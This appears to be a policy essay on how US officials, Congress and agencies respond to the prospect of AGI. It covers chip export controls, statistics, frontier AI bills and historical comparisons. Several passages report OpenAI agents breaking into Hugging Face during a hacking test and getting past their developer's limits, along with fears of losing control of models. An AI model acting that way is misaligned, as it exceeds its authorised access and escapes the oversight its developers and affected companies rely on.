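Roe's notes suggest most of the members who took AGI seriously saw it as a security problem. He lists 21 of them and describes about a third as worried only or mainly about losing a race with China. He mentions job losses for just one, Senator Chris Murphy. His scoring covered extinction and China but not employment, so it missed some members' economic concerns. For example, he describes Senator Bernie Sanders only as worried about safety, although Sanders had already called for a robot tax.

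Members of Congress who worry about AI have different concerns. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee's roundtable in April. One member was alarmed that federal workers might be giving chatbots sensitive data, another asked about fake pornographic images, and a third feared that a military AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers kill. None of these concerns depends on AGI or implies a large change in the economy.

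### How official views moved

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority rating. Congress did not create the program. The commission clearly expected AGI to matter, but mainly as something to win in the competition with China.

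The same view dominated a House hearing on China in June 2025. According to the U.S. Congress (2025) transcript, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and called the film's rogue machines a form of AGI. He then said China was making an "all-out push to dominate AGI", a stronger claim than Beijing's published plans support. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, in the newsletter Transformer, praised the members' grasp of the subject and said it would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. The members had begun to discuss AGI, but a film about a war with machines gives legislators little reason to think about wages or taxes.

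About 80 officials and experts had a more careful discussion at the Capitol that September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that they disagreed about what AGI means and when it might arrive, and that many doubted the case for a Manhattan Project. One speaker described AGI as mental labor limited only by the supply of compute. Growth models that produce explosive growth rest on nearly the same assumption, so at least some people in the room were thinking about the economy.

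In late 2025, Marsh judged in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that only "a handful of individuals" in the three branches of government understood the situation. He wrote as a guest of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that takes very rapid progress seriously. His definition of understanding includes seeing the automation of AI research as the core problem, so an official who had studied that argument and rejected it might not count. But he also found that even basic knowledge of how companies train AI had not spread through the government, a criticism that doesn't depend on any forecast.

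Events in 2026 changed officials' views more than forecasts had. In March Anthropic warned officials about Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By May the Trump administration was planning an order to help AI companies and government cybersecurity programs share more information. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) infer, from signals they call inconsistent, that officials had started to take the danger of cyberattacks seriously. Senator Josh Hawley, who often speaks about jobs, emphasized national security when Raw Story interviewed him that spring (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026).

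The administration still wanted advanced AI even as it grew more afraid of it. In a June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to get the most advanced models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster. The Pentagon had already argued in its January strategy that moving too slowly was riskier than using imperfectly aligned AI.

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) reports growing concern in both parties that developers could lose control of their models. Mauro (2026) notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About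 Artificial Intelligence* that the security practitioners finished answering their survey just before the break-in became public, so their answers don't show its effect.

The break-in was also evidence about AI's potential economic effects, because agents that can cooperate on a long, difficult attack could probably cooperate on long, difficult paid work too. But the official responses were about hacking and control.

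In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic after four months, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of lawmakers, mostly Democrats, then called for urgent action. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of treating the issue as urgent, and many Democrats spoke of it as an issue to take up in 2027.

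Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence three weeks later. By asking for outside auditors and internal checks, the administration accepted that the most advanced models need special precautions. That was a real change for a government that had mostly treated such checks as an obstacle. But the accord's reported terms cover only safety, so it is weak evidence that the administration changed its beliefs about the economy.

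Concern about jobs grew separately, mostly without reference to AGI. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, promoted a bill to add questions about AI to federal surveys. Experts told a Senate subcommittee that AI might do more to change people's tasks than to cause mass unemployment, according to *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that more than 200 economists and prominent figures in AI urged governments that month to prepare for social and economic disruption. Layoffs and voters' fears pushed Congress to discuss the subject, but Senator Hawley told Politico, "We haven't done anything."

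### Who informs officials

AI companies know more about their models than anyone in government. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that a company may not disclose what its internal models can do, so officials may not know how far AI has advanced. They suggest that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial readiness for national defense, to require each leading company to submit a confidential report every quarter. Respondents in a study by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues widely agreed that the government can't check AI companies' claims for itself. Several feared that companies would use this advantage to shape policy for profit.

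Congress also lacks technical expertise. It lost its technology advisers in 1995, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for bringing them back. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond says technical talent is scarce, especially on the right. Lobbyists can fill the gap. Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026) reports that they turned more of their attention to Congress in March 2026, after the White House sent it a framework for AI legislation. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants a ban on developing superintelligence, says it has given more than 100 briefings to members and their staff.

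A company's warning about its own model is hard to interpret because it also advertises the model's abilities. Anthropic had a commercial reason to describe Mythos as powerful whether or not the danger was real. Independent testing could resolve much of the uncertainty about the danger, but without it officials have to judge the company's motives.

Many officials deal with this uncertainty by discounting dramatic claims. A senior House Democrat told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility, and that Coxon was wrong. This skepticism is reasonable, since forecasts of AGI have often failed. But Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic when he left, so a wish to promote the company doesn't explain his warning. Officials can reject his date and still accept that AI agents broke into another company's systems.

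Economists usually give officials a much calmer picture than AI companies do. Most of the estimates the Council of Economic Advisers collected are modest, but they describe an economy without AGI. An official could easily mistake them for forecasts of AGI's effects.

### Elections and voters

Short terms of office weaken officials' incentive to prepare for AGI. Suppose AGI has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2032, in line with the security practitioners' median, and that the chance is the same every year. For a House member who takes office in January 2027, the chance of AGI arriving during the two-year term would be about 21 percent. Preparing would take money and effort during that term, and a successor would probably get the credit.

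Elections also interrupt learning. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats take over the majority in January. New people will then run committees and decide what to study. A special committee on AI could keep some of the expertise together. The senior Democrat who dismissed Coxon supports one because other members' staff would not have to learn the subject in detail. Marsh thinks Congress still has more continuity than the executive branch, where a new president can replace the leadership all at once.

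Voters want the government to do more about AI but rarely base their votes on it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most said Trump's administration and Congress take AI's risks too lightly (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). In another poll, 80 percent wanted programs to help workers adjust to AI (Kornbluh and Rodney, *Milken-Harris Poll*, 2026). Yet only 6 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled around the start of June named AI among their two most important issues (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). About 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only about 2 percent both thought so and ranked AI that high. The break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's warning came later and may have raised these numbers.

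Party loyalty now influences what members of Congress want to do about AI. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* finds that Democrats mostly favor more safeguards and Republicans mostly favor leaving the industry alone. In January, Roe found no partisan split in who took AGI seriously. Both findings can be right, because members who expect the same technology can disagree about whether regulation would make it safer or let China win.

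### Whether "Super Intelligence" is more than a new name

The administration uses the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the term alone does not show that officials expect AI to surpass people. Nor does it help them treat such AI differently from ordinary software, because an agency could use it for both a program that sorts mail and a system that outperforms every scientist.

The administration's new usage makes it harder to distinguish today's AI from the far more advanced AI that others call superintelligence. Sanders has said he will propose a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond today's. A reader who applied the administration's usage to his proposal would think he wanted to ban chatbots. The Commerce Department's November rule on remote access to "American Super Intelligence Technology" would work the same way under any name, though.

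Trump may sincerely expect AI to exceed human abilities. He has also compared it with the Industrial Revolution, which is a statement about the economy. But the new name is no evidence that his officials have worked out how such AI would affect employment or tax revenue. The accord's audits are better evidence of understanding, because they treat the most advanced models differently from others.

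### The case for moderate expectations

Officials who expect gradual change may be right. The best-known argument for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish progress in AI research from the creation of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow, they argue, because organizations have to change how they work and people rightly demand proof of safety before letting software make important decisions. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and people to spend more of their time supervising machines.

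If they are right, impressive results from AI laboratories are a poor guide to how soon GDP will rise. The economic data since 2025 mostly fit their argument. They show little clear productivity gain from AI, and economists at the Federal Reserve found only small effects on jobs. Congress is an example of wide but shallow adoption, as most policymakers use AI daily but the legislative process works much as before.

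Progress in AI since 2025 is harder to reconcile with such a slow timetable. Models that could once complete software tasks that take a person about an hour can now complete tasks that take a work week, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that computers can check code and proofs automatically, but most work can't be checked this way. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research is a more serious challenge to their view, because one organization is reorganizing its work around AI in months. But Anthropic employs some of the world's best AI engineers, and a hospital or an insurance company would probably take much longer to make a similar change.

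The break-in at Hugging Face tests another part of the normal-technology argument, that people can control AI with familiar methods such as limited permissions and monitoring. OpenAI's agents got past limits set by one of the world's leading AI developers. Engineers learned to make boilers and aircraft safe by studying accidents, as defenders of this view can point out, but that worked because each accident did limited damage and the machines did not improve during the investigation.

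Someone who accepts the whole argument could still expect large effects on workers. Acemoglu, whose growth forecasts are among the lowest, told Guggenheim that AI will probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. In a labor force of 170 million, that is about 1.7 million jobs a year, roughly as many as American employers ordinarily cut in a month. The economy could absorb this loss if it were spread evenly over ten years and many occupations, but much less easily if most of it fell on office workers in two or three years.

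Moderate expectations do not justify a lack of preparation either. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather better evidence and make society more resilient, partly because nobody can be sure how AI will develop. Even a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving by the end of 2032 averages about 1.7 percent a year, which is higher than the 1 percent annual chance of flooding that the federal flood insurance program uses to draw its maps.

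## How American institutions slow or shape the response

Officials who accept even a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2032 still have to get the government to act on it. Laws, agencies, budgets and routines tend to keep policy as it is after circumstances change, which political scientists call institutional inertia. Delay can enter at any of five steps:

1. noticing that something has changed;
2. agreeing on what the change means;
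3. finding the legal authority to respond;
4. obtaining money;
5. building something or enforcing a rule.

A government can pass through some of these steps in weeks and spend years on another.

### Long calm and sudden change

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy usually changes little for years and then a great deal at once. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

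Leaders can attend to only a few problems at a time, so they leave most subjects to small groups of agencies, committees and industries that share an outlook. These groups make minor adjustments and resist larger ones. Critics can break a group's control by changing how people see the issue or by taking it to a different institution. In the 1960s, most Americans saw nuclear power as cheap energy, and one federal commission and one congressional committee largely controlled it. Opponents argued that nuclear power was dangerous and took their case to courts, states and other committees, and the old arrangement collapsed within about a decade.

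Friction, the effort it takes to change a policy, helps explain why policy moves in jumps. Suppose a problem grows by one unit a year, but changing the law is so hard that officials act only when the law is ten units out of date. Policy stands still for nine years and moves by ten units in the tenth. Friction does more harm when the problem speeds up. If a problem doubles every year and a response takes three years to design and carry out, the response will fit a problem one eighth the size of the real one.

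Baumgartner, Jones and their colleagues later found this pattern in US federal budgets. Most yearly changes were tiny, but very large ones were more common than a bell curve would predict. The theory is much less useful for forecasting, because it can't show when the next large change will come or whether it will be sensible.

### Why guidance moves faster than construction

The Wilson Center's audit sorts the AI Action Plan's 103 recommendations by status.

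| Status on August 27, 2026 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed as an administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

Administrative outputs are things like published frameworks and purchasing procedures, so even the seven completed recommendations may have changed little outside the government. The 33 recommendations in the last row may include work that agencies have finished but kept secret.

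A department can usually publish guidance with the staff and money it already has. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, quickly negotiated agreements that give them access to commercial AI. But Congress's auditors found that four agencies, including the GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. There is little evidence that agencies now buy AI more wisely.

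A data center may need a federal permit, local approval, a utility's consent, a manufacturer's transformers and an investor's money, and a delay in any one of them can hold up construction. If each had an 80 percent chance of arriving on time, independently of the others, all five would arrive on time in only about a third of cases. The Wilson Center attributes the lack of finished infrastructure mainly to how hard it has become to build anything in the United States, and less to this administration.

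Programs that share existing equipment can avoid much of this delay. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power from 13 agencies and 28 private contributors, has supported more than 600 research teams. The plan also proposed a market for reserving computing power in advance, but the government had not created one. In August 2026, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to finance computing power privately.

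### How long Chinese firms could rent restricted chips

To close the gap that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad, the government only had to issue a document, so almost all of the delay came from the earlier steps.

The first broad US chip controls, from October 2022, generally left Chinese companies able to rent restricted chips through the cloud, and this gap took about five months to notice. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company on the US blacklist, was renting Nvidia A100 chips, according to Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. The Commerce Department replied that it "vigorously investigates potential violations", according to Techzine's *Chinese AI companies avoid US sanctions by using cloud services*. But renting was generally not a violation, because the department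 did not count remote access as an export.

Experts then disagreed that the gap needed closing. In *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, published in May 2023, CNAS advised against restricting Chinese customers' access to cloud computing because a ban looked unworkable and might backfire. When Commerce asked for comments that October, CSET replied in its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* that new controls already covered the most worrying case, in which Chinese cloud companies ran their own data centers abroad. Heim and Egan, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), saw an advantage in renting access to chips, because a government can regulate a service more precisely than a chip that has already been exported. They wanted to use this control to target abuses such as military modernization.

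These were good reasons to hesitate in 2023. By August 2024, however, Reuters had found public tender documents in which several Chinese organizations sought to rent restricted chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese organizations use public cloud to access restricted AI chips* (2024).

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to give the Commerce Department legal authority over remote access to AI chips. It passed the House in 2024 but died in the Senate without a vote, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted some remote access, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and promised a replacement, which took 18 months to arrive.

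Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025. In the House debate on January 12, 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the argument for it by saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). A committee had approved the bill 51–0, and the House passed it 369–22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). In June 2026 it was still in the Senate Banking Committee (PolicySoup, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill will expire again if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

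In November 2026 the administration acted without the bill. Its new rule requires licenses for chips that will serve large Chinese customers remotely, rather than for the remote access itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". If that is correct, an earlier administration could have written a similar rule, and the lack of legal authority was a smaller obstacle than Congress thought.

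Lawler's bill would still strengthen the controls. Commerce could require a license for the access itself and punish violations directly. Its main threat now against data centers that already have the chips is to withhold future exports. Public comment did not cause the delay either, since the rule took effect on November 19 and Morrison Foerster notes that comments remain open until January 19, 2027.

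The rule came 44 months after the first reports about iFlytek. If the computing power used to train a leading model grew 4.5-fold a year, it would have risen about 250-fold in that time.

### What the agencies fought about

Commerce issued the rule, but its Bureau of Industry and Security announced that Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered it and drafted it themselves. Commerce may have made this unusual statement to give credit, or because it wanted companies and Beijing to blame someone else.

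The Megaspeed scandal probably sped up the rule rather than prompting it. The rule appeared days after the scandal led Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. But The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported by late August that officials were already working on it.

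A related dispute, over whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, is better documented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that his department, the Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had favored the listing for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026) calls this an unusually public rebuke.

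The Commerce Department leads a committee with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, that can add a company to the list by majority vote. Commerce can't formally block a listing alone, but it runs the process and publishes the result, so it can delay a decision that most of the others support.

Citing six unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion three times, in May, in August and on November 5. By their account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick delayed each time and warned that the controls would "start a trade war with China". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, add that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce to act since autumn 2025, and that it had added no companies to the Entity List for more than a year. Commerce denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent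 had confronted Lutnick.

If the unnamed sources are right, a cabinet secretary can avoid carrying out a president's decision by promising to study the options until the president turns to other matters. But Trump may not have wanted strict enforcement much. He had allowed H200 sales to China and was trying to preserve the trade truce. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) quotes him as saying "I understand both sides of it" and suggesting that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. In that case, much of the delay was a policy choice, and the agencies were arguing over a real trade-off. The sources also mostly took Bessent's side, so they had a reason to blame Lutnick.

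The deadlock ended within about two weeks of the scandal becoming public, when the administration issued the remote-access rule and announced the blacklisting of Megaspeed and six other companies. These events fit Baumgartner and Jones's theory well, because a dispute about trade became a story about suspected espionage, and the Treasury and the National Security Council took over work that normally belongs to Commerce. The trade war that Lutnick reportedly predicted had not started by early December, though only a few weeks had passed.

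### Late statistics and missing staff

Errors, gaps and delays in official statistics can make economic change hard to notice. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that its monthly surveys had overstated employment that March by about 911,000 jobs. A government shutdown then stopped the bureau from collecting household data for October, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month. The bureau's detailed figures for individual occupations combine three years of surveys, so a sudden fall in the number of junior programmers would show up only gradually.

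These delays would also weaken income support triggered automatically by falling employment in an occupation, because payments could start a year or more after the layoffs. Private payroll records would be faster, but they cover only some employers. The Census Bureau already asks firms about their use of AI every two weeks, which shows that the federal government can collect data quickly. Determining whether AI caused a job loss is harder than collecting data quickly.

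Agencies also need people who can act on what they learn. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids and hospitals from hackers, lost roughly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce. A 75-day shutdown of its parent department then put the remaining staff on furlough. By May 2026, as officials grew more worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks, the agency planned to fill just over 300 posts. Filling them all would replace less than a third of the people it lost, and new employees take time to train.

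Research funding has also fallen short. A national commission on AI called for $32 billion in nondefense AI research and development by fiscal year 2026, but spending was about a tenth of that. The November chip rule adds to the Commerce Department's workload by requiring it to review exports to five more countries and determine which data centers are serving Chinese customers.

### Three proposals for frontier AI

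Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish testing, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

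None of the three bills is law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed before the new Congress meets in January. Even after the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take another 18 months to begin. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow sixfold during those 18 months. A new agency needs time to hire testers and write procedures, but Congress could shorten the wait by funding that work before it agrees on the agency's powers.

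Putting the regulator in Commerce also has a drawback, because the department promotes American AI exports. Its handling of Megaspeed suggests that one secretary's view of trade could hold up a security decision. An independent agency would avoid that conflict but take longer to set up. All three proposals mainly concern dangerous models, so even passing them quickly would do little to help displaced workers or replace lost tax revenue.

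### The atomic bomb and Sputnik

The US government has sometimes responded to a new technology much faster.

| Case | Warning | Decision to act | Response in place | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | October 1939 | October 1941 | Manhattan Engineer District, August 1942 | 34 months |
| Sputnik | October 1957 | April 1958 | NASA opens, October 1958 | 12 months |
| Rented chips | March 2023 | by August 2026 | remote-access rule, November 2026 | 44 months |

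In October 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt received a letter signed by Albert Einstein, warning that uranium might be used to build extremely powerful bombs. Roosevelt set up a committee within days, but its first grant for experiments was only $6,000. The slowest step was agreeing on what the discovery meant. Many scientists doubted that anyone could build a bomb in time for the war, until a British study in 1941 concluded that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would be enough. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort in October 1941, and the Army created the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942.

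Sputnik needed much less interpretation, since anyone with a suitable radio could hear it. President Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency six months after the launch, and Congress passed the law in July 1958. NASA could open quickly because it took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees and several laboratories. The government had also launched the first American satellite, in January 1958, on a rocket it had built for other purposes.

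Neither case closely matches AI. Roosevelt could keep the bomb secret from most of Congress, and wartime budgets made its cost easy to hide. Both programs also had a single technical goal, while preparing for economic change could involve taxes, schools, unemployment insurance and electricity. Private companies build AI, and its economic effects won't begin on a set date. These differences would excuse a slow response to job losses better than a slow response to rented chips. The rule on rented chips required no construction, yet it took longer than setting up the Manhattan Project. The comparison also makes governments look faster than they usually are, because historians remember the occasions when governments responded.

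### When waiting is worth it

The best argument for slow institutions is that they give people time to find mistakes. American officials built the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one, but Germany had given up on a large bomb program by 1942. After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, when the United States was ahead. The AI Diffusion Rule is a smaller example. The Biden administration issued it in its last week, and nobody enforced it.

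RAND's finding that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully supports the opposite conclusion. The finding concerned a follower, not a leader like the United States, but the reasoning applies to any self-reinforcing problem, because a small change at the start affects everything later. House China committee chairman John Moolenaar made a similar complaint about chips in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), where he welcomed the November rule but said that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

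How long officials wait to act should depend on how much acting costs. Suppose being unprepared for rapid AI-driven change would cost the country $20 billion, and a $2 billion program would prevent the loss. The program is worth starting if the chance of rapid change is above 10 percent. A $10 billion program would be worth starting only if the chance were above 50 percent, while spending $100 million on planning and better statistics would be worthwhile if it were above 0.5 percent. Waiting can still make sense if officials will soon know more, but they will learn little if nobody is collecting the data.

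Caution is a much better reason to delay a large tax on automation than to put off speeding up job surveys or hiring technical staff, and it is a poor reason to leave laws undrafted. If policy changes in bursts, then when a crisis comes, officials will have only weeks to choose among the proposals that are ready. The remote-access rule appeared so soon after the Nvidia scandal because officials had been working on it since at least August.
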